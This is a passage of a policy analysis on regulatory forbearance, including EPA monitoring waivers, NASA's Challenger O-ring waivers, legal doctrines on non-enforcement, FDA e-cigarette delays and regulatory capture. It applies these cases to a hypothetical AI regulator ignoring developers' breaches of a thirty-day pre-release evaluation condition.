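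The study also linked the extra pollution to 53 percent more Covid-19 cases and 10.6 percent more deaths. These figures deserve more caution than the one for pollution. An earlier draft, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020), used case data that began on 22 March, only four days before the announcement, which left very little time to check whether the two groups of counties were following the same trend. A 53 percent jump in cases is also a lot to attribute to a 12 percent rise in pollution while a new virus was spreading unevenly across the country.

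The EPA relaxed monitoring and reporting without changing any emission limit, as the American Enterprise Institute stressed in its defence of the policy, *Correcting the record on the EPA decision to ease reporting requirements*. But a plant that can skip its tests is less likely to get caught exceeding its limits, so lowering q for the reporting duties lowered p for the duties that the reports were there to check. Facilities carried out 40 percent fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than a year earlier, according to EDGI's *More Permission to Pollute*. Some of that decline must be due to the pandemic. But Grist reported that only 325 facilities told the EPA they could not submit their water-quality reports, while more than 16,500 failed to submit them.

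The University Network's *Power Plants May Emit Higher Levels of Pollution During Government Shutdowns* describes a different gap in enforcement, a furlough of EPA staff. Penn State researchers compared coal-fired power plants before and after the furlough and found significantly more particulate pollution around them. A furlough stops inspections as well as penalties, so this comparison doesn't isolate q either, but it suggests that the pandemic was not the only cause of the 2020 result.

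For AI, the lesson about monitoring is more useful than the 11.8 percent figure. Many AI duties are to report or to allow inspections, so a regulator that excuses a few late incident reports loses much of its ability to notice anything worse, even though the lapses may seem harmless. Researchers would also struggle to measure the damage afterwards, because there are only a handful of developers and no independent measurements like those from air-quality monitors outside a plant.

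### Costs and motives outside the formula

The formula alone predicts far more violations than regulators find. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that most firms seem to comply even though penalties are limited. Researchers outside economics attribute this to social norms and company cultures that favour compliance, and to pressure from the public as well as regulators. Some firms would give the evaluator thirty days because they promised to, or because they want to know what it finds. The sociologist Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls calculation amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taints it so that intentional wrongdoing or harm results. The formula describes firms that calculate in this way, which not all firms do.

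Customers, investors and courts can also punish a breach that the regulator ignores. Suppose the developer expects a breach to cost it $30 million in lost contracts and lawsuits, whatever the regulator does. The regulator then has to supply only the remaining $20 million of deterrence, and the necessary q falls from 0.2 to 0.08. The developer keeps complying until the twenty-third ignored breach. But this works only if outsiders find out about breaches, which is less likely when the agency closes files quietly.

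Competition, among other effects, makes forbearance more damaging than the formula implies. If every developer waits thirty days, each loses little by waiting. Once one releases after twenty days without a penalty, the others lose customers while they wait, so they gain more from breaching. If that gain rises from $50 million to $80 million, the developer in the example needs a q of 0.32 to comply, and it stops complying at the fourth ignored breach instead of the eighth. A developer that wants to comply on principle faces the same pressure, and its board will ask why it alone should lose customers by following a rule that nobody enforces.

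The longer a regulator waits, the harder it also becomes to start enforcing. When it issues its first fine, it has to explain why it let earlier breaches go. The fined developer will complain of unfair treatment, even if the agency still has the legal power to fine it, and a legislative committee may ask what harm the earlier breaches did. Officials can put all of this off by doing nothing, much as bank supervisors have delayed closing failing banks while the losses grew. A new head of the agency has less to explain, which is one reason enforcement often changes with the leadership.

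### The O-ring waivers before Challenger

Forbearance can also change what the regulator's staff believe. Officials who let repeated breaches go unpunished and see no harm may come to regard such breaches as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built from stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings, according to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. But a 1977 test showed that the metal parts of a joint moved apart under pressure instead of together, which could leave the backup ring useless. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed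 the boosters, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". NASA used larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1" because it had accepted that the backup ring might not work and that a single failure could therefore destroy the shuttle. The shuttle programme required such systems to survive one failure, but NASA waived that rule for the joint on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which the man who signed it denied. Years later, some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as having a backup.

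Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981, and from early 1984 it did so on most flights. In response, engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. They showed in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, and NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5 percent.

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The second ring had held, but gas had eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, and Marshall's problem assessment committee then placed a "launch constraint" on all later flights. By Marshall's definition, a constraint remained until someone resolved the problem or showed sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight.

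Mulloy waived the constraint for every flight that followed, six in a row before Challenger's. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint required him to present the latest data at each preflight review and show that they were still within NASA's experience. He blamed the failure on a leak test whose pressure was too low to catch a faulty ring, and NASA had since doubled the pressure. But the test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and Mulloy agreed that such holes were the main cause of the erosion. After NASA raised the pressure for nozzle joints, 88 percent of flights had erosion or escaping gas in those joints.

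The constraint arose from a nozzle joint. Marshall noted no similar constraint in its problem report on the "field joints" between the booster's segments, where the backup ring was less dependable. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why the analysis should be trusted for the field joint if it had failed for the nozzle joint. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch knew of neither the constraint nor the six consecutive waivers.

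In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." The request had come from Marshall. On 23 January 1986 Marshall's records listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called this an error and said it was why the constraint had not come up as an open item in Challenger's review.

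Four days later, with freezing weather forecast for the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest flight so far. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, though their engineers still opposed launching. Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. A field joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

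### Mistake or misconduct

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how Vaughan researched the book. She began with the view that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule, as the commission's findings seemed to show. She chose the three most controversial alleged violations for close study and discovered, more than a year into the project, that all three had complied with NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

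In Vaughan's account, NASA went through the same cycle many times. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. In each review, engineers compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted. The standard therefore fell a long way between 1977 and 1986, although nobody decided to lower it.

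Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of this persuasive but thought Vaughan had claimed too much. Showing that people followed the procedures does not prove they did nothing wrong, since people can use procedures as cover. He also noted that she had limited access to events inside Thiokol. The engineers there recommended against the launch without hard data, which was very unusual and may mean they had been more worried beforehand than the documents show. His objection seems fair. Vaughan's evidence rules out the simplest story of reckless rule-breaking, but it can't show what each manager privately believed.

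On either reading, deterrence would not have helped much. NASA's managers already stood to lose a crew, a shuttle and their careers. They launched because they believed, or had persuaded themselves, that the joint would hold.

Mulloy's decisions were formal waivers with recorded reasons, not silent forbearance, so recording a reason is not enough to protect a condition. He had imposed the constraint himself and could waive it, and his superiors did not know it existed. His reasons relied on earlier flights. NASA did have a limit calculated in advance, 0.090 inches, but when a ring exceeded it, Marshall found an explanation and kept flying.

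NASA was supervising its own programme, whereas an AI regulator supervises somebody else's product, but the regulator's staff could still drift in the same way. If five developers in turn release after twenty days of testing and nothing bad happens, officials will be tempted to conclude that twenty days is enough. They might be right, in which case they should propose changing the rule. But testing is meant to catch the rare dangerous model, and five harmless releases are little evidence of how often one will come along. The inference is even weaker than it was at NASA, because NASA kept flying much the same booster, while each new frontier model can do things that the previous ones could not.

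## Whether long non-enforcement changes the law

Suppose the regulator has ignored every breach of the thirty-day condition for eighteen months. A new head of the agency wants to enforce it, but a developer's lawyers argue that the condition has lapsed because everybody has been releasing early with the agency's knowledge. American courts would almost certainly reject that argument if she only wanted to enforce the condition from now on. The developer would have a better case, though still not a strong one, if she tried to fine it for breaches during those eighteen months.

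### The orthodox argument

The standard reply to the developer has two premises:

1. A condition changes only when somebody with the power to change it does so by a formal act, such as passing a statute or amending a licence.
2. Leaving a breach alone is not a formal act.

It follows that the condition still binds, however long the regulator has ignored it.

The facts behind the Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953) cast serious doubt on the first premise. Two local laws of 1872 and 1873 made it a crime for restaurants in Washington, D.C., to refuse to serve people because of their race. Officials did not enforce them, and for about 75 years the city licensed restaurants as though the laws did not exist. When prosecutors finally charged a restaurant company with turning away Black customers, it argued, among other things, that the laws had lapsed through disuse.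 The Court disagreed, because repealing a law is as much the legislature's job as passing one, and officials could not repeal these laws by ignoring them. If a defendant honestly did not know about a forgotten law, that is a reason to enforce it leniently, but it does not affect whether the law is valid.

The Court added, however, that it would have found the case "more troublesome" if these had been licensing laws that the city's commissioners had modified over the years under their own legislative powers. An AI regulator that can vary a developer's licence has a similar power. If it renewed the licence three times knowing that the developer gave evaluators only twenty days, the developer could argue that the regulator had in effect varied the condition. A rule that variations must be in writing would defeat most such arguments.

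An older Supreme Court case, *Utah Power & Light Co. v. United States* (1917), supports the second premise. Power companies had built dams, pipelines and power houses in federal forest reserves without applying for permits. When the government sued, they argued that forestry officials had watched them build and had implicitly agreed. This was a claim of estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on its word or conduct after someone else has reasonably relied on it. The Court held that officials' neglect of duty is generally no defence when the government sues to enforce a public right. The companies had to get permission or stop using the land. They also had to pay the reasonable value of their past use, but not the rates in the government's regulations, which they had never accepted.

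In *United States v. City and County of San Francisco* (1940), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a condition much like one in a licence. Congress had allowed the city to generate hydroelectric power in Yosemite National Park on the condition that it not sell the power to a private utility for resale. The city distributed its power through such a utility under an arrangement that federal officials had approved, but the Court still enforced the condition.

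Lower courts kept looking for exceptions, but in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) the Supreme Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, had asked how much he could earn without losing it. Navy staff gave him an out-of-date rule, and he lost $3,993 in benefits by following it. The Court ruled against him on the ground that only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury, and declined to rule out estoppel altogether. A developer resisting a fine isn't asking for a payment from the Treasury, so the decision does not settle that developer's case.

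The orthodox argument is therefore well supported, but it proves only that the condition still exists. A court can accept that the condition is valid and still refuse to let the government punish someone for breaching it.

### Fair notice

Due process in the United States requires the government to give people fair notice of what it will punish. *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017), by the law professor Zachary Price, traces the defence that officials misled the defendant about the law to three Supreme Court cases. A legislative commission in Ohio let witnesses believe they had a right to refuse to answer its questions, and the state then convicted them for refusing. Police in Louisiana let protesters demonstrate across the street from a courthouse, and the state convicted them for demonstrating near it. A chemical company was convicted after the trial judge stopped it from showing that it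 had relied on a federal agency's long-standing reading of a pollution statute. The Court overturned the convictions in all three cases, between 1959 and 1973.

In each case officials had indicated that the conduct was legal. Courts have mostly refused to extend the defence to people who relied on a promise not to prosecute. From 2009 the Justice Department issued a series of memos telling federal prosecutors to leave most state-approved marijuana businesses alone. Prosecutors still charged some sellers, who cited the memos in their defence. Judges rejected that defence because no memo had stated that selling marijuana was legal under federal law.

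Inaction alone can still matter if a rule is unclear. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corporation* (2012), two employees who promoted drugs to doctors sued for overtime pay. Labor Department regulations denied overtime to "outside salesmen". Drug companies had put such employees in that category for decades, and the department had never brought a case against any of them. In the litigation, it argued that the companies had been wrong all along. Judges at the time normally deferred to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations. The Supreme Court refused to do so here because the department's long and conspicuous inaction suggested that it had not thought the practice unlawful, and because its new reading would have exposed companies to huge liability for past conduct.

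The decision protects companies less than it might seem to. After refusing to defer, the Court read the regulations for itself and found the department's view unpersuasive. As Price points out, the company could still have lost if the department's reading had been the best one, decades of inaction or not. In the restaurant case, too, the Court mentioned that disuse can be evidence of whether a legislature ever granted a power, but thought this irrelevant because the old laws were so clear. (American courts now defer to agencies much less in any case, after Supreme Court decisions in 2019 and 2024, so an agency has less deference to lose.)

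The clarity of the rule would also matter in the Commerce Department's chip disputes. Companies that rented AI chips to Chinese customers before the department's new interpretation in November 2026 would have a reasonable argument against penalties under *Christopher*, though the department's three years of inaction are far shorter than the several decades in that case. Exporters who ignored the AI Diffusion Rule would have had a harder time contesting penalties, because that rule was clear and the department had promised only not to enforce it.

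### Why courts protect so little reliance

Somebody who trusts a promise of non-enforcement can suffer as much as somebody who trusts a mistaken statement of law. Price accepts this, and says the separation of powers explains why the two are treated differently. Officials may overlook violations that have already happened, but only Congress can permit future ones. If courts enforced every promise of non-enforcement that someone had relied on, a president could cancel a statute by inviting people to break it. English kings once claimed this power to suspend laws, and the US Constitution denies it to presidents by requiring them to execute the laws faithfully. In 1806 Justice William Paterson, presiding at the trial of a man accused of preparing a private military expedition, refused on this ground to hear evidence that the executive branch had approved the plan.

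Fan, in *Legalization Conflicts and Reliance Defenses*, argues for more protection. She would allow a defence when the officials who enforce a criminal law expressly acquiesce in another government's decision to legalise the conduct, as with state marijuana laws, because she thinks officials otherwise lull people into a trap. Her argument is strong for a small shopkeeper with a state licence. But a frontier developer that gives an evaluator twenty days instead of thirty would seldom have a second government's permission to rely on, and it can pay lawyers to explain the risk.

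Price himself would protect reliance in four situations, three of which could arise with AI developers. First, if an official tells a particular company that its plan is lawful, Price would sometimes bar civil fines as well as criminal penalties, even if the assurance came in a formally non-binding letter. He would not let a company with good lawyers rely on an interpretation that the agency could not reasonably have held. Second, if people report their own violations because the government has promised leniency, he would bar the government from using those reports against them, though it could still prove the violations by other means. A regulator that encouraged developers to report their own breaches would be making that kind of promise. Third, he would protect reliance when Congress itself forbids enforcement, for instance through a budget bill, because then officials have not overridden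 the legislature.

Price's fourth exception is a limited form of desuetude, the doctrine that a law long left unenforced loses its force. Federal courts have never adopted a broad version, but West Virginia's highest court recognises one for conduct that is wrong only because a law forbids it, if people have violated the law openly and pervasively and the government has followed a conspicuous policy of non-enforcement. Price would require an open policy of non-enforcement that had lasted fifteen years. The government could then punish conduct from the period of the policy only if it showed that it had enforced the law in comparable cases. It could still announce a change and enforce the law from then on.

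Price admits that fifteen years is an arbitrary figure. He chose it partly because a policy that long would have survived several presidential terms and probably a change of party, which suggests that the public no longer supports the law. Eighteen months of quietly closed files would be neither long enough nor open enough to meet his standard. The restaurant laws also make desuetude less attractive, because a rule that disuse voids a law would have rewarded the officials who ignored those laws and the restaurants that broke them. Price tries to avoid this by excluding undeclared neglect, and he gives the failure to enforce federal civil rights laws in the Jim Crow era as his example.

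Price's theory covers federal law, and courts have not adopted most of his exceptions. California would be the one suing developers under SB 53, and its courts are more willing to consider estoppel, weighing the unfairness to the defendant against the damage to public policy. Price notes that a California court let the state order the removal of an illegal billboard that had stood for 22 years, while in 1992 the state's supreme court blocked penalties against a contractor that had tried in good faith to comply with wage rules. The state was trying to end a breach in the first case and to punish one in the second. Still, California courts seldom find for a defendant when a safety or environmental policy is at stake, and a developer that knew it was breaching its own published framework could hardly claim good faith.

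### Legitimate expectations in Britain and the EU

British and EU courts ask whether a public body has created a "legitimate expectation". If the body's promise or settled practice has led someone to expect certain treatment, a court may require it to provide that treatment, or at least to give a warning before changing course. An English tax case from 1996 is an unusually close parallel to the thirty-day condition because it involved a deadline. Companies had two years to claim a particular relief for losses. For more than twenty years the Inland Revenue accepted late claims from Unilever without complaint, and then it refused some. The Court of Appeal held that the Revenue could not enforce the deadline against Unilever without notice. The deadline remained valid, and the Revenue could apply it after giving a warning.

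An American court would probably have found for the tax authority, so the English approach gives firms more protection against sudden enforcement. But in another tax case, in 2011, the UK Supreme Court would protect reliance on a practice only if the practice was so clear, widespread and well established that it amounted to a commitment. English judges also hesitate to enforce an expectation that the public body had no legal power to meet. In 2003 the Court of Appeal held that the Environment Agency could not go on treating a stretch of the Thames as private, as it and its predecessors had done for decades, because it had no power to take away the public's right to navigate there.

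The EU's Court of Justice held in 1988 that nobody can rely on a legitimate expectation against a precise provision of EU law, even one created by a national authority's conduct. So a provider could not claim a right to keep failing to file incident reports because the AI Office had ignored earlier lapses. The court has been more lenient about past conduct. In 1987 it annulled an order to recover state aid from a Dutch shipbuilder because the Commission had taken 26 months to decide, long enough for the company to assume it had no objection. The AI Act also requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate, so a provider could cite the regulator's earlier silence to argue for a smaller fine.

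### E-cigarettes without authorisation

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) treatment of e-cigarettes is a recent example of long and open forbearance. Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs FDA authorisation before it can sell a new tobacco product. The FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, when thousands of products were already on sale without authorisation. Removing them overnight would have pushed some adult users back to cigarettes, so the FDA let them stay on sale for two years while manufacturers applied and for another year while it considered the applications.

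In August 2017, before the first deadline arrived, the FDA issued guidance postponing it to 2022 for e-cigarettes and 2021 for cigars. It wanted time to write clearer rules and to see whether vaping helped smokers quit. The Act still required authorisation, so the FDA was forbearing from enforcement nationwide until those dates.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued in March 2018, though outsiders can rarely bring such cases. Judge Paul Grimm ruled for them on 15 May 2019. He vacated the guidance because the FDA had broken the law by issuing it without first inviting public comment, as he recalled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. He also held that the Act's plain words keep such products off the market until the FDA approves them, according to FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings*. He later set a new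 deadline of May 2020, which he moved to September because of the pandemic. The manufacturers had protested that they needed longer, but Grimm found that the industry had purposely avoided the requirements, in a passage quoted by the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, one of the plaintiffs.

Teenage vaping rose steeply during these years. In the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had vaped in the past 30 days rose from 11.7 percent in 2017 to 20.8 percent in 2018 and 27.5 percent in 2019, then fell to 19.6 percent in early 2020. Grimm found that the FDA's delay had contributed to the rise, according to *Federal Judge Rules FDA Acted Illegally in Delaying Required Review of E-Cigarettes* by the American Lung Association, which was a plaintiff.

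These figures cannot show how large the role was. The rate had already reached 16 percent in 2015, before the FDA regulated e-cigarettes, and then dropped. The later surge coincided with the success of Juul, a small device that delivered a lot of nicotine. The whole country was under the same policy, so there is no comparison group of teenagers. The fall in 2020 is also hard to interpret because it followed the court's ruling, an outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries, and a rise in the legal age to 21. The most one can say is that the FDA could have removed some products during the surge if it had enforced the 2018 deadline.

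Manufacturers applied to sell millions of products, and the FDA rejected most of the sweet-flavoured ones it considered. Two companies challenged their rejections, arguing that the FDA had demanded different evidence from what it had told applicants it wanted. Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* reported that a federal appeals court agreed and called this a "regulatory switcheroo". In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. It found that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position, and returned the case to the appeals court to reconsider one remaining issue, the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans.

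The Court had held in 2009 that an agency changing its policy must normally give reasons that take account of "serious reliance interests". The companies' argument rested partly on FDA guidance about which types of vape the agency would pursue first. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes Justice Alito's answer that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. An AI developer that has counted on a regulator's leniency will find this hard to overcome.

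It may not cover every non-enforcement policy. In 2020 the Court set aside the first Trump administration's attempt to end DACA, a programme that deferred deportation for people who had come to the country as children, partly because officials had not considered how participants relied on it. But DACA gave work permits and other benefits to participants who applied individually, while the vape companies had no comparable document from the FDA.

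The FDA openly tolerated e-cigarette sales for years, but this gave manufacturers no right to stay on the market. By January 2025 it had authorised 34 e-cigarettes, all tobacco or menthol flavoured, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*. Neither lawsuit tested whether the FDA could have fined companies for sales it had publicly allowed, and its legal case for doing so would have been much weaker.

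### The thirty-day condition after eighteen months

The new head of the agency can therefore announce that every release from 1 March will need thirty days of outside access. American courts would give the developer little help against that. A British court might ask whether she had given enough notice, and a few months' warning would probably satisfy it.

She may also be able to act on some older models. If the condition makes it a continuing breach to keep a model on sale without the full thirty days, she could order the developer either to give an evaluator the missing ten days now or to withdraw the model. Companies in the Utah forests and the vape market were in this position because they had started without permission and could not continue without it.

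Whether the agency can fine the developer for the past eighteen months is a harder question, and the answer depends largely on how the agency behaved in that time. If it said nothing, the developer has a weak defence, since "thirty days" is clear, though a judge who can choose the size of the fine may still make it a small one. If the dispute is about something vaguer, such as whether "access" includes access to a version without safeguards, the agency's silence helps the developer, because accepting the restricted version for eighteen months would suggest that the agency thought it was enough.

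A letter from the agency can help the developer more than silence, depending on its wording. If the agency writes "We do not intend to take action," it is only making a promise about enforcement, which gives the developer almost no protection under the federal cases. "Restricted access satisfies the condition" is a statement about the law, and a court might well refuse to let the agency fine a company that had followed it. Even a statement of that kind would probably not protect a developer told that twenty days counts as thirty, because no reasonable reading of the condition supports it. An agency can reduce these risks by reserving its rights in its letters, but only if it does so before the breaches accumulate.

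If she decides that fines for past breaches are not worth the litigation, the developer keeps what it earned by breaching. In the earlier example, it earned $50 million from each early release, so four releases in eighteen months would bring in $200 million. Other developers will notice this. Even if they comply after 1 March, they may conclude that the next time a regulator stops enforcing, they can profit by breaching early and stopping when warned.

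## Capture at the enforcement stage

A regulator that ignored early releases for eighteen months may have given in to the developers, lacked the staff to pursue them, or thought the rule pointless. Critics tend to call all of these regulatory capture, often because they dislike the result. But an accusation of capture means little unless evidence could disprove it.

### What an accusation of capture has to show

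In the classic account of capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry typically acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organise, while millions of customers who each lose a little won't bother. In his account, firms mostly want the state to protect them from competitors, for instance by limiting who may enter the trade. A regulator captured in this way could therefore be very strict with newcomers.

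*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, describes "corrosive" capture, in which firms use their influence to weaken regulation instead of using regulation to block rivals. Enforcement capture is mostly of this kind. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them.

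Carpenter's standard for proving capture is demanding. An accuser needs three things:

1. A benchmark, meaning a defensible account of what the public interest requires.
2. A shift in policy or enforcement away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wants.
3. Evidence that the industry's own actions caused the shift.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts this into a two-part definition of capture, in which the outcome must be against the public interest and must result from industry influence. A policy failure without industry involvement does not count as capture, even if companies profit from it.

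The statute seems to supply the benchmark for the thirty-day condition, but a breach does not always harm the public. An accuser would have to show that the missing ten days mattered, perhaps because evaluators often find serious problems late in their work. The shift might be visible if the regulator had punished the first few breaches and then stopped. The cause is hardest to prove, because developers always want early releases, and getting them does not show that they influenced the regulator. The accuser needs a reason to believe that officials would have acted differently if the developers had not tried to influence them.

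### Other explanations for the same leniency

At least four causes other than capture can lead an agency to close the same files. They would leave somewhat different patterns, so an investigator with access to the agency's records could often tell them apart.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Leniency follows contact with a firm, or favours firms with the most access | Meeting records, drafts from before and after meetings, overruled staff recommendations |
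| Too few staff | The agency drops minor cases first and does more when its budget grows | Caseloads, backlogs, the seriousness of dropped cases |
| Dependence on industry expertise | Leniency is greatest on technical questions and rare when anyone can count the breach | Whether officials asked outside experts, and whether those experts disagreed with the firm |
| Political direction | Enforcement changes suddenly, for many firms at once, after an election or an instruction | Written instructions, dates, changes of leadership |
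| Honest disagreement | Officials give the same reasons in similar cases, including for firms without influence | Earlier speeches and dissents, internal analysis |

Even with good information on timing, it is hard to tell whether the EPA's relaxation of reporting rules in 2020 was a case of capture. The oil industry asked for relief six days before the announcement, which is consistent with industry influence. But plants were short of workers that March, and the agency would probably have relaxed some requirements anyway. A draft written before the request that offered narrower relief than the final policy would be much stronger evidence of capture than the timing of the request.

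Andrew Ferguson dissented from the FTC's order against Rytr a year before the agency set it aside under his chairmanship. An official who expressed a view before he had the power to act on it probably believes it. This counts against the idea that someone persuaded him to change his mind, but it doesn't rule out influence at an earlier stage, because firms can lobby for the appointment of people who already sincerely agree with them.

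The explanations also overlap. Wei and colleagues list underfunded enforcement as a possible result of capture. If developers persuade a legislature to cut the regulator's budget, the industry has caused the resulting leniency, even if the inspectors are honest and overworked. An agency can also have several of these problems at once. This may be true of the AI Office, which has limited staff, while the EU faces American trade pressure.

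From inside an agency, dependence on industry expertise is the explanation that looks most like capture. Regulators need to talk to developers, who know their models best. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The witnesses gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. An official who can't separate the two may become lenient without noticing. She would have little excuse for overlooking ten missing days, but she might well ask the developer whether a restricted version of the model counts as "access".

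### Why capture may grow with time

An official who overlooks a breach may expect the developer to return the favour later. No court will enforce that bargain, so the developer could accept the leniency and give nothing back. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as the result of repeated interaction between an interest group and an agency. In a repeated relationship, each side has a reason to keep its word because it wants the other's help again.

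A much simpler example than Martimort's shows how this works. Let *v* be the value of one lenient decision to the developer, *b* the cost of the reward it gives in return, and *d* the chance, after each decision, that the two will deal with each other again. If the developer withholds the reward, it saves *b* today but the official never helps it again. It then loses *v* − *b* in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*). The developer therefore keeps its word if

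b ≤ (v − b) × d/(1 − d), which simplifies to b ≤ d × v.

If the official wants a reward worth 60 percent of what her leniency is worth, the bargain holds only when the chance of meeting again is at least 60 percent. An official who handles one case and moves on has little to fear from refusing a favour or to gain from granting it. The reward could be money, but it could also be same-day replies from a compliance team or an invitation to speak at a conference.

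The formula shows when a bargain can last, but the bargain may take years to form because each side can learn whether to trust the other only through small favours. This is a reason to expect a young agency to be harder to capture than an old one. However, capture need not grow as an agency ages. In Martimort's model, the long-run outcome depends on how much the legislature, the regulator and the firm care about the future, and on what each of them knows. How hard it is to make side deals also depends on the design of the regulatory institutions.

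Frontier AI seems well suited to such relationships, because the few developers will probably deal with the same few specialists in government each time they release a model. Rotating those specialists between companies would lower *d*, but each new official would need months to learn how a company's systems work.

Job offers can make it easier for a firm to obtain leniency from officials. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a firm may prefer promising an official a lucrative job to paying a bribe, because serving officials can see the job and learn from it that the firm rewards leniency. De Chiara and Schwarz nevertheless find that a complete ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that takes account of what the official reported about the firm. For instance, an agency might bar officials from joining a company they had cleared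 but allow those who had reported problems to join.

### Lenient and strict bank supervisors

Theoretical models show that capture is possible, but measuring it requires something like two regulators applying the same rules to the same firm. American banking provides such a comparison. Since the mid-1990s, a federal and a state supervisor have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, in an arrangement meant to cut paperwork. Both supervisors rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble) on the same criteria. The timetable is fixed in advance, so the timing of the stricter supervisor's visits doesn't depend on how the bank is doing.

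*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings supervisors gave banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors made 62 percent of the downgrades and 45 percent of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital while a federal supervisor was in charge, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

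The banks' later history suggests that state supervisors' ratings were too lenient, despite their knowledge of local banks. Banks that federal supervisors had rated more harshly than state supervisors did were more likely to end up in severe distress. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the ratings was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood of such distress. Agarwal and colleagues do not treat this as proof of cause, but it is consistent with the idea that lenient ratings delayed corrective action. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the contrast between federal and state supervisors to estimate the effects of strict supervision early in the 2008 financial crisis.

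The study then tested three explanations for the leniency: control, confusion and corruption. The evidence best supported control, meaning that state supervisors wanted to protect the local economy. A rise of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment rate increased the relative leniency of its supervisors by about 50 percent. This is worrying because supervisors became most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble.

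"Confusion" means a lack of money or skill. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the budget relative to the assets under supervision made no systematic difference. An AI regulator that is too lenient because its staff do not understand the models may therefore gain little from hiring more people with the same background.

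The term "corruption" covered capture by the banks, including through examiners' later jobs in finance. Leniency was unrelated to a state's record of convictions for official corruption or its ranking for integrity. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter. Agarwal and colleagues had been more open to capture as an explanation in an earlier draft, where they wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states.

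The evidence that state supervisors were more lenient is much stronger than the evidence about why. The timetable decided which supervisor examined a bank, but states' unemployment rates and staff training were not assigned in any comparable way. The study took its job figures from online CVs and used them to measure both the quality of examiners and the revolving door. If better examiners are stricter and also get more job offers, their strictness could hide any tendency to go easy on future employers. The "control" and "corruption" explanations also overlap, because a bank that wants leniency will talk about local jobs, and a supervisor who spares it for that reason may be acting on its lobbying. Finally, if banks had softened both supervisors equally, the comparison would show no difference between them.

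### Lawyers who leave the SEC

The bank study could only compare whole states. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tracked the careers of individual lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The 336 lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31 percent had joined private law firms and 58 percent were still at the SEC.

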